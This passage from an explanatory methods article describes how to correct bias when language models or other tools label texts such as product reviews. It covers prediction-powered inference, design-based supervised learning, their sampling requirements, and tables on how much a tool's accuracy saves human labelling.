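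The team has to estimate the weight from the same small sample, so the method can do worse than human labels alone. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that to avoid this with $n$ human labels and normally distributed data, the correlation between the tool's labels and the person's must be at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. That is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. They also found that estimating the weight and the average from the same labels tends to make the interval too narrow. The team can prevent this by using one half of the labels for the weight and the other half for the average, then swapping the halves, but the correlation must then be somewhat higher.

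### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, correct the labels themselves, so that a team can put them into an ordinary regression:

1. The tool labels every text.
2. The team draws a random sample, in which each text has a known chance $\pi$ of selection, and experts label it.
3. A statistical model learns to predict the experts' labels from the tool's labels and other facts, such as the product. The team divides the texts into several parts and predicts each part using only expert labels from the others.
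4. Each text gets a corrected label $\tilde y = g + \frac{R}{\pi}(y - g)$, where $g$ is the prediction, $y$ is the expert's label, and $R$ is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise.
5. The team runs its regression on the corrected labels.

Suppose experts label one review in 20, and the prediction for a certain review is 0.9. If the review isn't in the sample, its corrected label is 0.9. If it is in the sample and the expert gives it a 1, the corrected label is 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.9. If the expert gives it a 0, the corrected label is 0.9 − 20 × 0.9 = −17.1.

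These values are correct on average, although they make no sense as labels for single reviews. Each sampled review represents 20 reviews, so its error counts 20 times. Over repeated random samples, a review's corrected label averages to the expert's label, whatever the model predicted.

For the coats and boots, correcting the estimated gap with 250 expert labels per product would bring it back to about zero, ±3.8 points. Using the expert labels alone would give an uncertainty of ±5.3 points. The uncorrected interval was much narrower, at ±1.3 points, but it was centred on a gap that doesn't exist.

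The wider interval is correct, but a true gap of three points would usually go undetected. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, correction greatly reduced the number of false differences, but it could raise the rate of missed real ones by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels.

More surprisingly, design-based supervised learning also did slightly worse on average than analysing the human labels alone. Card expected the method to help and suspects that a few cases may have distorted the average. In another study Card mentions, the method usually needed 800 to 1,000 human labels to help. The penalty that Mani and colleagues calculated for a related method may partly explain the result, because design-based supervised learning also has to estimate from a small sample how much weight to give the tool's labels.

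### What the corrections guarantee and what they need

With enough human labels, both methods remove the bias and give 95% intervals that contain the true value about 95% of the time, even if the annotator is very inaccurate. Without correction, high accuracy doesn't guarantee valid estimates. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a tool with 90% accuracy produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

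The guarantee holds only if every text has a known chance above zero of being chosen for people to label. A team may label more of the texts on which two models disagree, provided it also samples the others and weights the results. Neither method works if the team labels whatever looks interesting.

The labelled texts also mustn't have influenced the tool. The 150 held-out texts from a final test are suitable, and using them to correct the share requires no extra labelling.

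Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so any mistakes in those labels bias the corrected estimate. For ambiguous texts, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, using disagreement among models to estimate how many such texts there are. In the simplest version, if 4% of reviews clearly discuss long use and another 3% are disputed, the share discussing long use is between 4% and 7%. This range would still miss errors that all the models make.

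*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining at least three imperfect annotators instead of using correct labels. Errors shared by the annotators are a risk, as they were for the label model that combined keyword rules.

### Whether refinement is still worthwhile

Even if these corrections work with any annotator, improving the annotator is still worthwhile because a weak one saves almost no human work. Egami and colleagues combined 100 human labels with labels from Flan-UL2, an older open model, to estimate how common various categories were. The table shows the typical error of each estimate in percentage points.

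| Task | Model's accuracy | Model alone | 100 human labels alone | Both, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Power | 61% | 26.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

For misinformation, the model's labels were worth about 35 extra human labels. For toxicity, they were worth about four.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the saving depends on the squared correlation between the tool's labels and the person's. The next table applies this to a category found in 5% of reviews, with 500 human labels, 10,000 machine labels and the best weight $\lambda$.

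| Tool | Accuracy | 95% interval | Human labels needed for the same interval without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | ±1.9 points | 500 |
| Always returns 0 | 95% | ±1.9 points | 500 |
| Recall 40%, false positive rate 10% | 88% | ±1.9 points | 520 |
| Recall 80%, false positive rate 5% | 94% | ±1.6 points | 730 |
| Recall 90%, false positive rate 1% | 99% | ±1.1 points | 1,640 |

Raising the tool's recall from 80% to 90%, while cutting its false positive rate from 5% to 1%, saves about 900 human labels, or 15 hours of reading at a minute per label. Improving the weakest tool slightly would save very little, and the team might do better to spend the time labelling more reviews.

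*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that using a language model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels can make corrected regressions more precise, because a label of 1 could stand for a probability of 55% or 99%.

Refining the tool matters even more when people will use individual labels. The corrections fix an average but don't identify the reviews that the tool mislabelled. A shop that wants to show customers the reviews about durability will still leave out one the tool missed, such as a review saying a coat is "going strong two winters on", even if it has accurately estimated the share of reviews that mention durability.
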